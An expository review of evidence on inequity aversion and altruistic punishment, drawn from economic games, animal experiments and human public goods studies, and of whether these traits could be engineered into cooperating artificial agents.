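# Whether fairness and altruistic punishment can be built into artificial agents to make them cooperate

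## The proposal and the games used to test it

Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal treatment. Altruistic punishment means giving up something of one's own to penalise someone who breaks a norm, with no material gain in return. Many economists, psychologists and biologists think these two traits sustain cooperation among unrelated people who may never meet again. Some computer scientists have therefore proposed building both traits into machines so that the machines will cooperate without a central controller.

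*Fairness in multi-agent systems* (de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, 2008) is an early statement of the idea. A multi-agent system is a loose network of programs, robots and sometimes people that work together on problems too large for any one of them, such as scheduling air traffic or moving goods around a large warehouse. Designers usually assume that every agent is rational and self-interested, and then have to find a way to steer the agents towards a goal for the whole system. De Jong and colleagues instead take models of how humans arrive at fair outcomes and turn them into rules that drive an agent's decisions. They do this partly for efficiency and partly because many such systems work with people or on their behalf, and agents that ignore fairness may act against what those people expect.

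In the proposal, a puzzle called the Traveler's Dilemma illustrates the cost of pure self-interest. Two travellers separately report the value of lost luggage, up to $100. Both receive the lower of the two figures, with $2 added for whoever reported it and $2 taken from the other. Reporting one dollar less than the other traveller always pays, so two perfectly rational players undercut each other down to $2. People consistently report close to the maximum and receive $90 or more. The example shows that selfish reasoning can leave people with less money. It is weaker evidence that fairness is the solution, since people might report $98 simply because they don't follow the undercutting argument to its end.

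For the proposal to work, four separate claims have to be true:

1. The traits exist as described, in people and perhaps in other animals.
2. The traits sustain cooperation where they exist.
3. Engineers can build the traits into artificial agents, whether reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward) or language-model agents (large language models prompted to make decisions as players in a game or actors in a task).
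4. Agents that have the traits cooperate with people as well as with each other.

Evidence for one of these can have no bearing on the others. *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003) is a well-known report that capuchin monkeys refuse a poor reward when a neighbour gets a better one. That finding bears on whether the trait exists outside our species, but it could be right without helping an engineer judge whether the trait keeps a group working together.

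### A social dilemma in numbers

In a social dilemma, each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter, 2008) used a form in which four anonymous players sit at computers and each receive 20 tokens. They decide simultaneously how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to every player, regardless of who contributed it. This is equivalent to multiplying the pool by 1.6 and dividing the result equally.

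Suppose that each player puts in either everything or nothing. The earnings then follow from the rules:

| Players who contribute | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | The group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

If all four players contribute, each earns 32 tokens. If one withholds, that player keeps 20 tokens and collects 24 from the project, for a total of 44, while the other three earn 24 each. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps the original 20. A player who takes a share of the project without contributing to it is a free rider. However many others contribute, a player who switches from contributing to free riding gains 12 tokens and reduces the group's total by 12.

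Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the payoff of player *i* in general form as

π*ᵢ* = *y* − *gᵢ* + *a* · (*g*₁ + … + *gₙ*), with 0 < *a* < 1 < *na*,

where *y* is the endowment, *gᵢ* is the player's own contribution, *n* is the size of the group and *a* is the return to each player on each token in the project. The two inequalities contain the whole dilemma. Because *a* is below 1, a player who contributes a token gets back less than the token. Because *na* is above 1, the group as a whole gets back more. Here *a* is 0.4 and *na* is 1.6.

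Repeating the game does not produce cooperation if all players care only about money, know this about each other and know which round is the last. Nobody contributes in the last round because no later rounds can be affected. Contributing in the round before therefore brings no later benefit, so nobody contributes then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fehr and Gächter told their participants that the game would last exactly ten rounds, so the textbook prediction is that nobody ever contributes.

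### Two ways to dislike inequality

De Jong and colleagues adopt the definition of economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who describe inequity-averse people as willing to give up some material payoff to move towards a more equal outcome. *A comparative test of inequity aversion in domestic dogs and dingoes* (2021) describes two forms of this aversion in terms of what people will sacrifice. Disadvantageous inequity aversion is an unwillingness to receive less than a peer, and advantageous inequity aversion is an unwillingness to receive more.

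The two forms of inequality aversion encourage different behaviour in a public goods game. In the table's row with three contributors, the free rider earns 44 tokens and each contributor earns 24. A free rider who dislikes being ahead has a reason to contribute. A contributor who dislikes being behind could try to reduce the free rider's earnings, if the rules allow it, or could stop contributing too. If the other contributors follow, everyone earns 20 tokens, which is equal but also the poorest outcome for the group in the table. Inequality aversion does not by itself favour cooperation over shared failure, so much depends on which form an agent has and what else it can do about the gap.

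### The punishment stage

Experimenters add a second stage to each round, in which players see what each of the others contributed and may pay to reduce one another's earnings. In Herrmann and colleagues' version, a player can assign zero to ten points to each other member of the group. Each point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target. Players choose simultaneously and never learn who punished them. Punishment cost more in Fehr and Gächter's earlier version, where each point removed a tenth of the target's first-stage earnings and the punisher's cost rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten.

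Under the one-for-three rule, five points make free riding a losing choice in the example. They cut the free rider's earnings from 44 tokens to 29, below the 32 that full cooperation would have paid. The three contributors spend five tokens between them, and the group's total falls from 116 to 96. If the free rider then contributes fully, the group earns 12 tokens more than the original 116 in every later round, so two rounds make up the loss.

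Contributions and welfare therefore need to be measured separately. Welfare is the group's total earnings minus the costs of punishing and being punished. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, measure it on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody does. The group with one free rider scores 0.75 before any punishment and about 0.33 after the five points. If each of the three contributors had assigned four points, the group would have ended with 68 tokens, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed.

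Whether punishment counts as altruistic depends on what the punisher can expect to get back. In a group that stays together, a reformed free rider is worth 8 tokens a round to each of the other members, so a selfish player might punish as an investment. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran some sessions with fixed groups and others in which they reshuffled 24 participants into new groups of four every round. They also ran a version in which nobody met the same person twice, so a player who paid to punish could not profit from the offender's later conduct. "Altruistic" here refers to the punisher's costs and gains, not the motive, which Fehr and Gächter think is largely anger.

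The punishment stage creates two further roles. The first is the second-order free rider, who cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing to others. If two contributors pay to punish and a third does not, the third benefits from any resulting improvement without paying for it. The second is the player who punishes someone who contributed as much as they did or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. Their definition compares only the two contributions, so it also covers one complete free rider penalising another, although "antisocial" fits that case less well.

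Most of this literature concerns strong reciprocity. A strong reciprocator cooperates with those who cooperate and accepts a loss to punish those who do not, even when repayment is unlikely. By contrast, de Jong and colleagues describe ordinary reciprocity as helping someone while expecting that person to return the favour, or, in indirect reciprocity, expecting a third person to do so.

Inequity aversion and altruistic punishment overlap but are different traits. Each punishment point costs the punisher one token and takes three from the target, which narrows the gap between them by two, so a player who hates being behind has a reason to punish. If a point cost one token and removed only one, the gap would not change. A player who still paid would have to want something other than equality with the target, perhaps retaliation or the enforcement of a rule.

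### Games about dividing and observing

The ultimatum game has no common project and tests only how players treat the division of a sum. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide the money, say $10, with a second player, the responder. If the responder accepts, both take their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. They play once and cannot talk beforehand. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer the smallest one possible. Refusing an offer of $1 costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9. Because refusal both restores equality and punishes the proposer, the game is a sensitive test of reactions to unfairness but is poorly suited to distinguishing fairness from altruistic punishment.

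In both of these games, the person who punishes has also been harmed by the offence. *Do humans really punish altruistically* (2013) argues that such punishment may be revenge. The third-party punishment game is meant to exclude that motive. One player, the dictator, receives some money and may give any part of it, or none, to a passive recipient. An observer can then pay to reduce the dictator's earnings. In the experiments Fehr and Fischbacher designed for *Third Party Punishment and Social Norms*, the offence does not affect the observer's own earnings. They studied norms of cooperation as well as the norms of sharing tested in this game. Third-party punishment is the form closest to what the engineering proposal needs, because agents that punished only offences against themselves would leave many offences unpunished.

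Researchers test animals with a simpler exchange, since animals cannot read instructions about tokens and multipliers. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (2025) describes a typical procedure. Two animals sit in adjacent rooms, where they can see each other and two buckets of food, one preferred and one less preferred. The experimenter hands the partner a token, here a plastic tube, and holds out an open hand. If the partner returns the token within 60 seconds, it gets food. The experimenter then offers the subject the same trade. In the equity condition, both animals receive the less preferred food. In the inequity condition, the partner receives the preferred food and the subject still receives the less preferred one. Researchers count how often the subject keeps the token or rejects the food. *Parrots do not show inequity aversion* (2019) describes other versions,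 which reward only one animal or make one work harder than the other.

Refusal has a different effect here than in the ultimatum game, where a person who rejects a bad offer also takes away the proposer's money. An animal that throws back a piece of carrot loses the carrot while its partner keeps the better food, so the gap between them grows. This doesn't fit well with a definition of inequity aversion as a sacrifice made for more equality. The task can detect a protest at being worse off, but the subject has no way to correct the inequality.

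### Cooperation and the people outside the group

These games all count only the players' earnings. In the worked example, full cooperation raises the group's earnings from 80 tokens to 128, and the extra 48 come out of the experimenter's budget. Nobody treats that as a harm, because the experimenter intended to pay. Outside the laboratory, the players' gains may come at the expense of other people, who may object.

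If four sellers agree to keep their prices high, each would gain by undercutting the others, but all would do worse if everyone undercut. They therefore face a social dilemma as defined above. Cooperation here means keeping prices high, and punishing sellers who undercut sustains it, so customers pay more. Fehr and Gächter's own examples from working life have the same structure. They mention strikers who ostracise strike breakers, and workers on piece rates who punish colleagues for violating the group's production quotas. In both cases the employer is outside the group, and the workers' cooperation can go directly against the employer's interests.

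The fourth claim therefore does not follow from the other three. Artificial agents could treat one another fairly, punish every cheat among them and keep cooperating at the expense of the people they were supposed to serve. A fairness rule compares an agent's earnings with those of particular others, and a punishment rule applies to breaches of particular norms, so a designer must decide whose earnings and whose norms count. De Jong and colleagues allow for people among a system's agents, which would bring those people under the same rules. This would protect their share but also expose them to punishment whenever the other agents judge that they have failed to contribute.

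## Experiments on animals' reactions to unequal treatment

If a dislike of unequal treatment evolved because it protects cooperation, other cooperative animals should have it too. In *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported the first experimental test of this prediction in brown capuchin monkeys. Sceptics based their main objection on one of the experiment's control conditions.

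### The capuchin experiment

Brosnan and de Waal began with five female and five male monkeys. In early trials, only the females reacted when a partner got better food, so the main study used just those five. Each monkey traded small granite tokens for food beside a partner, another female from her group. The usual reward was a piece of cucumber, and the better one was a grape, which every monkey preferred in at least 90% of choices. Each monkey made 25 exchanges per test, and the partner always went first, so the subject saw her partner's reward before her own turn.

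The subject always received cucumber. What happened just before her turn varied between four tests, for which Emory University (2003) reported the share of exchanges that the subjects completed:

| Test | What the subject saw first | Exchanges completed |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Her partner traded a token for cucumber | 95% |
| Inequity | Her partner traded a token for a grape | 60% |
| Effort control | Her partner received a grape without trading | 20% |
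| Food control | A grape went into the empty place where a partner would sit | 55% |

In roughly half of the failed exchanges the monkey kept the token or threw it away. In the rest she traded it and then refused the cucumber, which she would normally eat.

The best-known result is the fall from 95% to 60%. Yet the monkeys refused slightly more often when the grape went to nobody than when it went to a partner. If they were objecting to a partner's better reward, they should rarely have refused when the other cage was empty. No grapes were visible during the equity test, so the fall might have come simply from seeing better food.

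Against this, de Waal (2003), in *Morality and the Social Instincts*, pointed out that refusals became rarer over the course of a test when the grapes piled up in an empty cage, but not when a partner was eating them. The monkeys may have got used to food nobody was eating but not to another monkey's advantage, or they may simply have found a grape harder to ignore when another monkey was chewing it. The effort control is harder for sceptics to explain, because completed exchanges fell to 20% when the partner got a grape without exchanging anything, though all of these results come from only five animals.

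### Comparison or disappointment

There are two main explanations for a refusal. One is social comparison, in which the animal objects because its partner gets more. The other is disappointment, in which seeing better food and not receiving it makes the poorer food less acceptable, regardless of what anyone else gets.

Researchers use two controls to distinguish disappointment at missing better food from comparison with a partner. In the empty-cage control, the experimenter delivers the better food to a place with no animal in it. In the shown-but-not-given control, the experimenter holds up the better food before the exchange, then gives both animals the poorer food. Both controls let the subject see better food without creating inequality. If disappointment alone explains the refusals, animals should refuse as often in these controls as when a partner gets the better food, but they should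 refuse less often in the controls if they are comparing themselves with a partner. Comparing equal with unequal rewards cannot distinguish the two explanations, since both predict more refusals when rewards are unequal.

Only some results pass this check. In a follow-up with 13 capuchins, described in de Waal's *Natural normativity* (2014), the mere sight of better food had little effect, and the monkeys reacted only if a partner actually ate it. The results for crows and ravens do not pass, though reviewers often count them among the positive cases. These birds traded less when a partner got a better reward, but *Kea show no evidence of inequity aversion* (Heaney, Gray and Taylor, 2017) points out that they traded even less when they merely saw the better food and had no partner. Great green macaws behaved similarly in *Parrots do not show inequity aversion*. They made fewer exchanges when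 rewards were unequal than when they were equal, but no fewer than when the better food went into an empty compartment.

An animal might also refuse food because it is disappointed in the person handing it out. Engelmann and colleagues tested this idea in chimpanzees by varying whether a human or a machine delivered the food and, separately, whether a partner was there to receive the better share. The chimpanzees refused food more often when a human delivered it, but a partner's presence did not increase refusals. This suggests that they expected better from the human and were not comparing their food with another chimpanzee's.

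Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019), in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, doubt that disappointment in the experimenter rules out a sense of fairness. To be disappointed, a chimpanzee must grasp that the experimenter could have done better, which is already a demanding thought. It may also feel unfairly treated and blame the human instead of the partner. That is a reasonable point about the animal's feelings, but it still has the animal blaming the human, and cooperation depends on how the animal responds to its partner. An animal that resents a stingy human, whatever its partner gets, has no particular reason to object when a partner takes too much.

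A monkey that has recently eaten grapes may also reject cucumber because its own reward has become worse. Roma and colleagues found this effect in capuchins, although their monkeys received food without having to trade for it. Brosnan and de Waal reanalyzed their data and found no difference between subjects that had already received grapes as partners and those that had not.

### Pooling the raw data

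Oberliessen and Kalenscher's table of published findings includes experiments in which an animal could only accept or refuse what it was offered. Twelve of these found an aversion to being worse off and six did not. These results appear to support inequity aversion, but counting them this way gives a study of five monkeys the same weight as a study of twenty-four. The count also does not show which conditions each group of researchers compared to reach a positive result.

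Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, avoided both problems by analysing raw data from the original trials. They requested data from the researchers behind 30 eligible publications and obtained it for 23. The data contained 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species, including apes, monkeys, parrots and crows. They included only conditions in which the animal had to do something for its food, because supporters of the inequity aversion hypothesis argue that animals ignore inequality in food they get for free.

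They recorded each trial as an acceptance or a refusal and fitted models of the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β* · *C* + adjustments,

where *p* is the probability of a refusal and *C* is 1 in the condition of interest and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *β* is positive if the condition makes refusals more likely. The adjustments allow species, studies and individual animals to differ both in how often they refuse and in how strongly they react to the condition. This prevents a few excitable animals with many trials each from producing an apparent effect for the whole set.

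The three models differ in what *C* stands for and which trials they include:

| Does the animal refuse more often when... | Studies | Animals | *β* (95% interval) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a partner gets a better deal? | 23 | 302 | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 0.09 |
| better food is on show, whoever gets it? | 23 | 302 | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 0.03 |
| a partner gets a better deal, compared with better food merely being on show? | 17 | 244 | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 0.99 |

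For an animal that refuses 10% of the time in the comparison condition, a coefficient of 0.257 would raise the refusal rate to about 12.6%, and one of 0.513 would raise it to about 15.7%. A coefficient of −0.001 would leave it at 10%.

The third model tests social comparison most directly, because the animal sees better food in every trial and the model tests only whether a partner's better reward makes a difference. The second model cannot do this alone, because the animal also sees better food in all or nearly all unequal conditions, so trials with a better-rewarded partner also contribute to the disappointment effect. Ritov and colleagues committed to the first model before collecting the data and added the other two afterwards as exploratory analyses.

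The two most studied species, chimpanzees and capuchins, showed no clearer sign of inequity aversion. In the first model, the coefficient was −0.075 for chimpanzees (*p* = 0.81) and 0.375 for capuchins (*p* = 0.29). The capuchin estimate is based on only 43 animals, and its interval runs from −0.294 to 0.979, so it is compatible with either a substantial effect or none. The effect of disappointment was not statistically significant in either species separately.

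"No evidence" is therefore an accurate title, but the data don't prove that the effect is zero. Under the third model's interval, an animal that refuses 10% of the time when better food is merely on show could refuse anywhere from about 7% to 14% of the time when a partner receives that food. The data rule out the dramatic, dependable protest that the capuchin experiment made famous, but not a small effect or one confined to a single species.

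Seven datasets are missing, but only one of those studies had reported inequity aversion, so their absence probably did not produce the null result. The studies that Ritov and colleagues chose to exclude may matter more. They left out the dog studies, most of which count how many commands a dog obeys before giving up, and experiments in which animals work together for food, which are closer to the situation in which a sense of fairness would be useful. They also lacked the information to test whether an animal refuses because its own rewards have recently become worse.

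Supporters reply that the effect depends on circumstances such as hunger, the gap in quality between the foods, rank, sex and personality. Any animal behaviour must depend on some of these. But hunger and the gap in food quality should also affect disappointment, and the pooled data do show disappointment. As for sex, Brosnan and de Waal found the reaction only in female capuchins, while one later chimpanzee study found it only in males and another only in females. When an effect shifts between subgroups like this, chance is a serious possible explanation.

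Ritov and colleagues cite experiments on people that used equivalent procedures and did find an effect of social comparison in addition to disappointment. In every culture studied so far, children as young as four will give something up to avoid receiving less than another child. The null result in animals therefore gives no reason to doubt that humans have this trait, though it does bear on how old the trait is and how widely species share it.

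### Dogs and bonobos

Much of the best remaining evidence for inequity aversion comes from dogs. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (McGetrick and Range, 2018) reviewed seven publications covering more than 140 dogs. In the first of these experiments, two dogs from the same household sat side by side while an experimenter asked each in turn to give a paw. The rewards were bread and sausage, with sausage the better one. A dog that received bread kept giving its paw even if its neighbour received sausage, or received bread without doing anything. But a dog that received nothing stopped sooner when its neighbour was being fed than when it was tested alone. It also showed signs of stress, such as yawning and licking its lips, more often.

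Researchers replicated this result with 32 new dogs. They also found it in pack-living dogs and in wolves that had learned to press a buzzer, so domestication probably did not create the reaction. McGetrick and Range describe it as a primitive form of inequity aversion. The dogs reacted when only their partner got a reward, but mostly did not react when both got one and the partner's was better.

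The weak point is the condition in which the dog worked alone. To match the movement of food in the other condition, the experimenter picked up a piece of food, moved it to the neighbour's empty place and put it back in the bowl. A dog might take this for an offer and keep working longer than it otherwise would. Dogs with a rewarded neighbour would then seem to stop early out of resentment, even if they had given up at the normal rate. In a later buzzer study with pet dogs, the food moved on a container behind a fence and was probably less tempting. Those dogs stopped as soon alone as they did beside a rewarded partner. McGetrick and Range acknowledge that the earlier findings could be a false positive but think this unlikely, partly because the dogs in the later study still showed more stress when a partner was fed.

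McAuliffe (2021), in *A comparative test of inequity aversion in domestic dogs (Canis familiaris)*, then tried a task that needs no training. An experimenter put food on one or both of two plates and called the animals over. After 15 rounds in which both received food, the subject got nothing for 15 more, and McAuliffe measured how soon it stopped coming. The 72 dogs and 11 dingoes behaved much the same whether or not a partner was being fed. Perhaps dogs react to unequal treatment only when they have learned to expect a reward for a particular task, in which case expectation would again be part of the explanation.

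*Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* came out after the meta-analysis and supports the opposite conclusion. It reports two experiments with the same six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. In the first, a token exchange, the bonobos refused more often when a partner received better food. The experimenters kept the better food visible throughout, so its presence alone cannot explain the difference. Refusals were rare, at 57 in 1,138 trials, and the researchers added data on bonobos from an older study to strengthen the analysis.

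Their second experiment repeated Engelmann's comparison of humans and machines. Unlike the chimpanzees, the bonobos did not behave as though they were disappointed in the human. But the researchers say the results were only partly consistent with inequity aversion. Each of the six bonobos also met only one kind of distributor, either the human or the machine, which makes the comparison between the two weak. The study is a good reason to test more bonobos, but it adds too few animals to overturn the pooled result.

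All of these experiments concern animals that are worse off. There is only patchy evidence that animals also dislike being better off, which is the kind of aversion that could move a free rider to contribute. De Waal cites a chimpanzee study in which the partner with the better food sometimes refused as well, which disappointment cannot easily explain. Oberliessen and Kalenscher list several experiments in which monkeys, chimpanzees and rats could choose between a fair and an unfair division and tended to choose the fair one. They could have done so because they disliked being ahead or because they liked seeing a companion fed. De Waal described the capuchins' sense of fairness as egocentric, since the monkey with the grapes did not share them with the one who had only cucumber.

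### Whether cooperative species evolve it

Brosnan proposed that inequity aversion evolved together with cooperation between unrelated animals. An animal that works with others needs to notice when a partner is taking most of the rewards, so that it can protest or find a better partner. This hypothesis predicts that capuchins and chimpanzees will object to unequal rewards, while solitary orangutans and sociable but less cooperative squirrel monkeys will not. Early results broadly fitted this prediction.

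*Parrots do not show inequity aversion* refines the idea. If inequity aversion is beneficial because it leads animals to leave bad partners, only species that change partners should have it. The parrots in that study pair for life and depend heavily on their mates, so they would lose more than they gained by leaving over a small inequality. This is plausible, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a negative result in a cooperative species can now count as support if that species pairs for life.

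Ritov and colleagues tested this more directly in their meta-analysis by rerunning their first model using only species in which earlier studies had reported inequity aversion, all of which are cooperative. That left 204 animals from 18 studies, and the coefficient was 0.200 (*p* = 0.25). If cooperative species don't show the effect, its absence in other species is weak evidence for the hypothesis. For example, Heaney and colleagues tested four kea, which do not seem to cooperate in the wild. The kea showed no inequity aversion, as the hypothesis predicts, but that would also be the result if no bird had it.

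Other comparisons have not supported the hypothesis. Cleaner fish cooperate but did not react to unequal rewards. McAuliffe mentions a study testing the prediction that dog breeds developed for cooperative work would react more strongly than other breeds. It found no difference.

Many animals may cooperate well without inequity aversion, which matters for the engineering proposal because it would mean that cooperation in general does not require this trait. Ritov and colleagues suggest that these animals may divide food by other means, such as dominance, where the higher-ranking animal eats first and the others accept it. A stable arrangement of this kind does not require animals to compare shares, but it may be a poor model for a system meant to treat its members fairly.

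### Punishment among animals

The ultimatum game should reveal more about punishment, since a refusal there also leaves the proposer with nothing. According to de Waal, chimpanzees in an early version by Jensen and colleagues offered their partners the smallest amount possible. He objects that the procedure differed a good deal from the human game and that the apes may not have understood it.

Proctor and colleagues designed a simpler version of the ultimatum game. One chimpanzee, the proposer, chose between two coloured tokens, one worth three slices of banana to each player and the other worth five to the proposer and one to the partner. The proposer passed the chosen token through a mesh to the partner, who could return it to the experimenter for the food or keep it, in which case neither got anything. Proposers preferred the token that gave them five slices when the partner was passive,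 but chose the equal split more often when the partner could refuse. Children aged three to five behaved similarly.

De Waal takes this as a sign that humans and chimpanzees approach fair outcomes in a similar way, but the proposers' behavior looks at least as much like sensible bargaining. They became generous when the partner could block the deal, whereas a proposer that disliked being ahead would have chosen the equal split with a passive partner too. The experiment would support altruistic punishment if responders turned down the unequal token, giving up one slice to deprive the proposer of five. De Waal describes what the proposers chose but does not report any such refusals.

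Punishment is common among primates. In one experiment that de Waal describes, researchers kept a troop of rhesus monkeys without water for three hours and then provided a single basin. The adults drank in order of rank. Infants drank alongside the highest-ranking males, and began to learn their rank through exclusion and punishment only in their third year. Adult male chimpanzees punish young males who come too close to a fertile female, and the young males usually learn after one or two punishments.

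These cases show that punishment can teach a lasting rule and that it benefits the punisher. The monkey that chases a youngster from the basin drinks first, and the male chimpanzee keeps a rival away from a mate. De Waal wrote that when animals are not treated as they expect, subordinates usually protest and dominant animals punish. The animals with the most reason to complain about an unequal division are therefore the least able to punish anyone for it.

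Policing is the closest animal behaviour to punishment on behalf of others. High-ranking male chimpanzees break up fights between other members of the group without favouring their friends and relatives. When researchers temporarily removed the individuals that did most of the policing from a primate group, grooming and play declined. An uninvolved animal that polices enforces something like public order, but it stops the fight without punishing whoever started it. De Waal also notes that the peacemaker may gain from a calmer group.

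He also concedes that other primates seem unconcerned about situations that don't involve them. That may be too broad, since some chimpanzees do intervene in other animals' quarrels. But this record contains no clear case of altruistic punishment by an outsider, in which an animal gives something up to punish an offence against another and gets nothing back. Designers who want agents to enforce norms on behalf of strangers would have to model them on people.

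### Two designs for an artificial agent

The dispute over the empty cage matters to engineers because social comparison and disappointment would be programmed differently. An agent built on social comparison reacts when it earns less than the others, while one built on disappointment reacts when it earns less than it expected. In the capuchin experiment, the disappointment agent would refuse cucumber only if seeing grapes raised its expectations, because its own reward never changed during the test. In a public goods game, it could base its expectation on what it usually earns, and the two agents would then behave quite differently.

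In the four-player example from the previous section, players are used to earning 32 tokens each after a period of full cooperation. One player then stops contributing and earns 44, while the other three earn 24. The first kind of agent reacts to earning 20 tokens less than the player who stopped contributing, and the second reacts to earning 8 tokens less than it is used to.

Suppose instead that nobody cheats, but the project becomes less productive and pays each player 0.3 tokens per token contributed instead of 0.4. Everyone still contributes everything, and everyone earns 24. The agent that compares itself with others detects no inequality and keeps contributing. The agent that relies on expectations detects the same fall from 32 to 24 as before. If it reacts by punishing others or by no longer contributing, it will harm a group in which nobody has done anything wrong.

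If the free riding continues, the second agent may come to expect 24 tokens and stop objecting, while the first still faces a gap of 20 tokens every round. That persistence is useful against free riders, but the first agent must be able to see other players' earnings, and somebody has to decide which players it should compare itself with. The second agent needs only its own history, so it is easier to build, but it cannot tell which player to blame.

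A designer could also combine comparison with expectation in one agent. Oberliessen and Kalenscher discuss Chen and Santos's suggestion that an animal may treat its partner's reward as the standard for its own, so that anything less feels like a loss. An agent built this way would form its expectations by watching others, and its behaviour alone might not reveal whether it was comparing its reward with theirs or only expecting a certain amount. Engineers can at least run the empty-cage control properly, because they can set an agent's expectations directly, unlike a monkey's. They could show the agent 44 tokens going to an account that belongs to no player while its own earnings fall from 32 to 24. If it protests as strongly as it did against the free rider, it is not responding to unfair treatment by another player.

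## Experiments on people who pay to punish free riders

People will give up money to punish someone they will probably never meet again, which none of the animals in the previous section clearly did. Fehr and Gächter tested this in early 1996 with 112 students at the University of Zurich, none of whom studied economics. Every student played ten periods of the public goods game with a punishment stage and ten without one, in either fixed or reshuffled groups of four. The instructions used the neutral terms "project" and "assigning points" to avoid suggesting that it was wrong for players to keep all their tokens.

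The textbook prediction of zero contributions holds with or without the punishment stage, because selfish players would never pay to punish. The students' actual average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled groups, all ten periods | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, last period | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all ten periods | 7.5 | 17.0 |
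| Fixed groups, last period | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last period with punishment, 82.5% of the students in fixed groups contributed everything they had, while 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the last period without it. Contributions also tripled in the reshuffled groups, and the results were similar in the sessions where nobody met the same person twice, so the students can't have been punishing only as a selfish investment.

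The threat of punishment raised contributions before anyone carried it out. Contributions jumped in the first period that allowed punishment when sessions began without it, and dropped as soon as the option disappeared when sessions began with it. Fehr and Gächter found a similar pattern in an experiment published in 2002, in which a player could spend one unit of money to take three from someone else. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows contributions rising from trial to trial with punishment and falling without it.

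### Whom people punish and why

The Zurich students punished players more heavily the further their contributions fell below the others' average. In fixed groups, each token of shortfall added about 0.4 punishment points, and each point removed a tenth of the player's earnings. If three players contribute all 20 tokens and the fourth contributes only 10, the fourth earns 38 tokens instead of 32, but can then expect to lose about 16 of them. Players seemed to understand why they were punished. When a member of a fixed group was punished for holding tokens back, that player contributed more in the next period 89% of the time, by 4.6 tokens on average. In reshuffled groups the figure was 78%, although the punishers themselves would probably not benefit from the higher contributions.

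Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment largely to anger. They found that free riding provokes strong negative emotions in those who cooperate, and that these emotions grow stronger the further the free rider falls below the group's standard. They compare this to the fuel shortage of 1979, when American motorists who could expect no repayment for defending a petrol queue still fought with drivers who pushed in, and one driver was shot dead.

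Anger may be useful because it makes a threat believable. A calm person who cares only about money will threaten to punish but then back down, because punishing costs money and the offence has already happened. An angry person is likely to go through with it. Potential free riders know this, which could explain why contributions rise before anyone pays a fine. A program would not need anger, since its designer could give it a rule to punish regardless of the cost. Other agents would still need to know about the rule beforehand or learn about it by being punished.

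We cannot tell from the results whether people punish because they dislike inequality or because someone has broken a norm. All four players receive the same amount from the common project, so a player who contributes 10 tokens less than another earns 10 tokens more. A larger breach of the norm therefore also creates more inequality. Fehr and Gächter describe the motive as an aversion to being the "sucker", which could include both motives.

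People also punish one another in games without a common project. Fehr and Gächter (1998) concluded from ultimatum games and related experiments that a large fraction of people will pay to reward kindness and punish hostility. They did so even when players were anonymous, and even when the experimenters could see only the overall results and not what each person did. A wish to impress the researcher is therefore an unlikely explanation.

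But Herrmann and colleagues note that people in some bargaining experiments also turn down unusually generous offers. Someone who refuses $7 out of $10 gives up $7 to avoid being $4 ahead of the proposer. An extreme dislike of being ahead could explain this, though suspicion of the proposer's motives seems at least as likely.

These experiments don't show that people will enforce norms on behalf of strangers, because even in the reshuffled groups the free rider has just cost the punisher money.

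### Higher contributions, lower earnings

Fehr and Gächter's groups initially earned less with punishment than without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth period on, and reshuffled groups only in the last two periods. By the final period, earnings were roughly 20% higher with punishment in fixed groups and 10% higher in reshuffled ones.

Those gains are much smaller than the higher contributions alone would have produced. Under the payoff formula, the rise from 3.2 to 18.2 tokens in the fixed groups should have increased earnings by about 41%, and the rise from 1.9 to 12.3 in the reshuffled groups by about 30%. So even in the last period, punishment used up at least half of the benefit it created.

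Under the cheaper one-for-three rule, each punishment point reduces the group's total by 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Each extra token contributed to a project like theirs increases the total by 0.6 tokens, so a point pays for itself only if it leads to about 6.7 extra tokens of contributions over the rest of the game. If it makes someone contribute one more token in every later period, the group needs seven periods to recover the cost, and a group that breaks up after five is left with a net loss.

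Dreber, Rand, Fudenberg and Nowak found no such recovery in *Winners don't punish* (2008). According to the Harvard Gazette's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008), 104 students from the Boston area played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-person social dilemma, with the same partner for several rounds. According to The Washington Times (2008), each player won 10 cents if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player lost 20 cents and the other won 30. In some sessions a player could also spend 10 cents to take 40 from the other.

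The option to punish increased cooperation but did not increase average earnings. Players who punished more tended to earn less, and the five highest earners never punished. The most successful players generally responded to defection by defecting in the next round, much like tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move.

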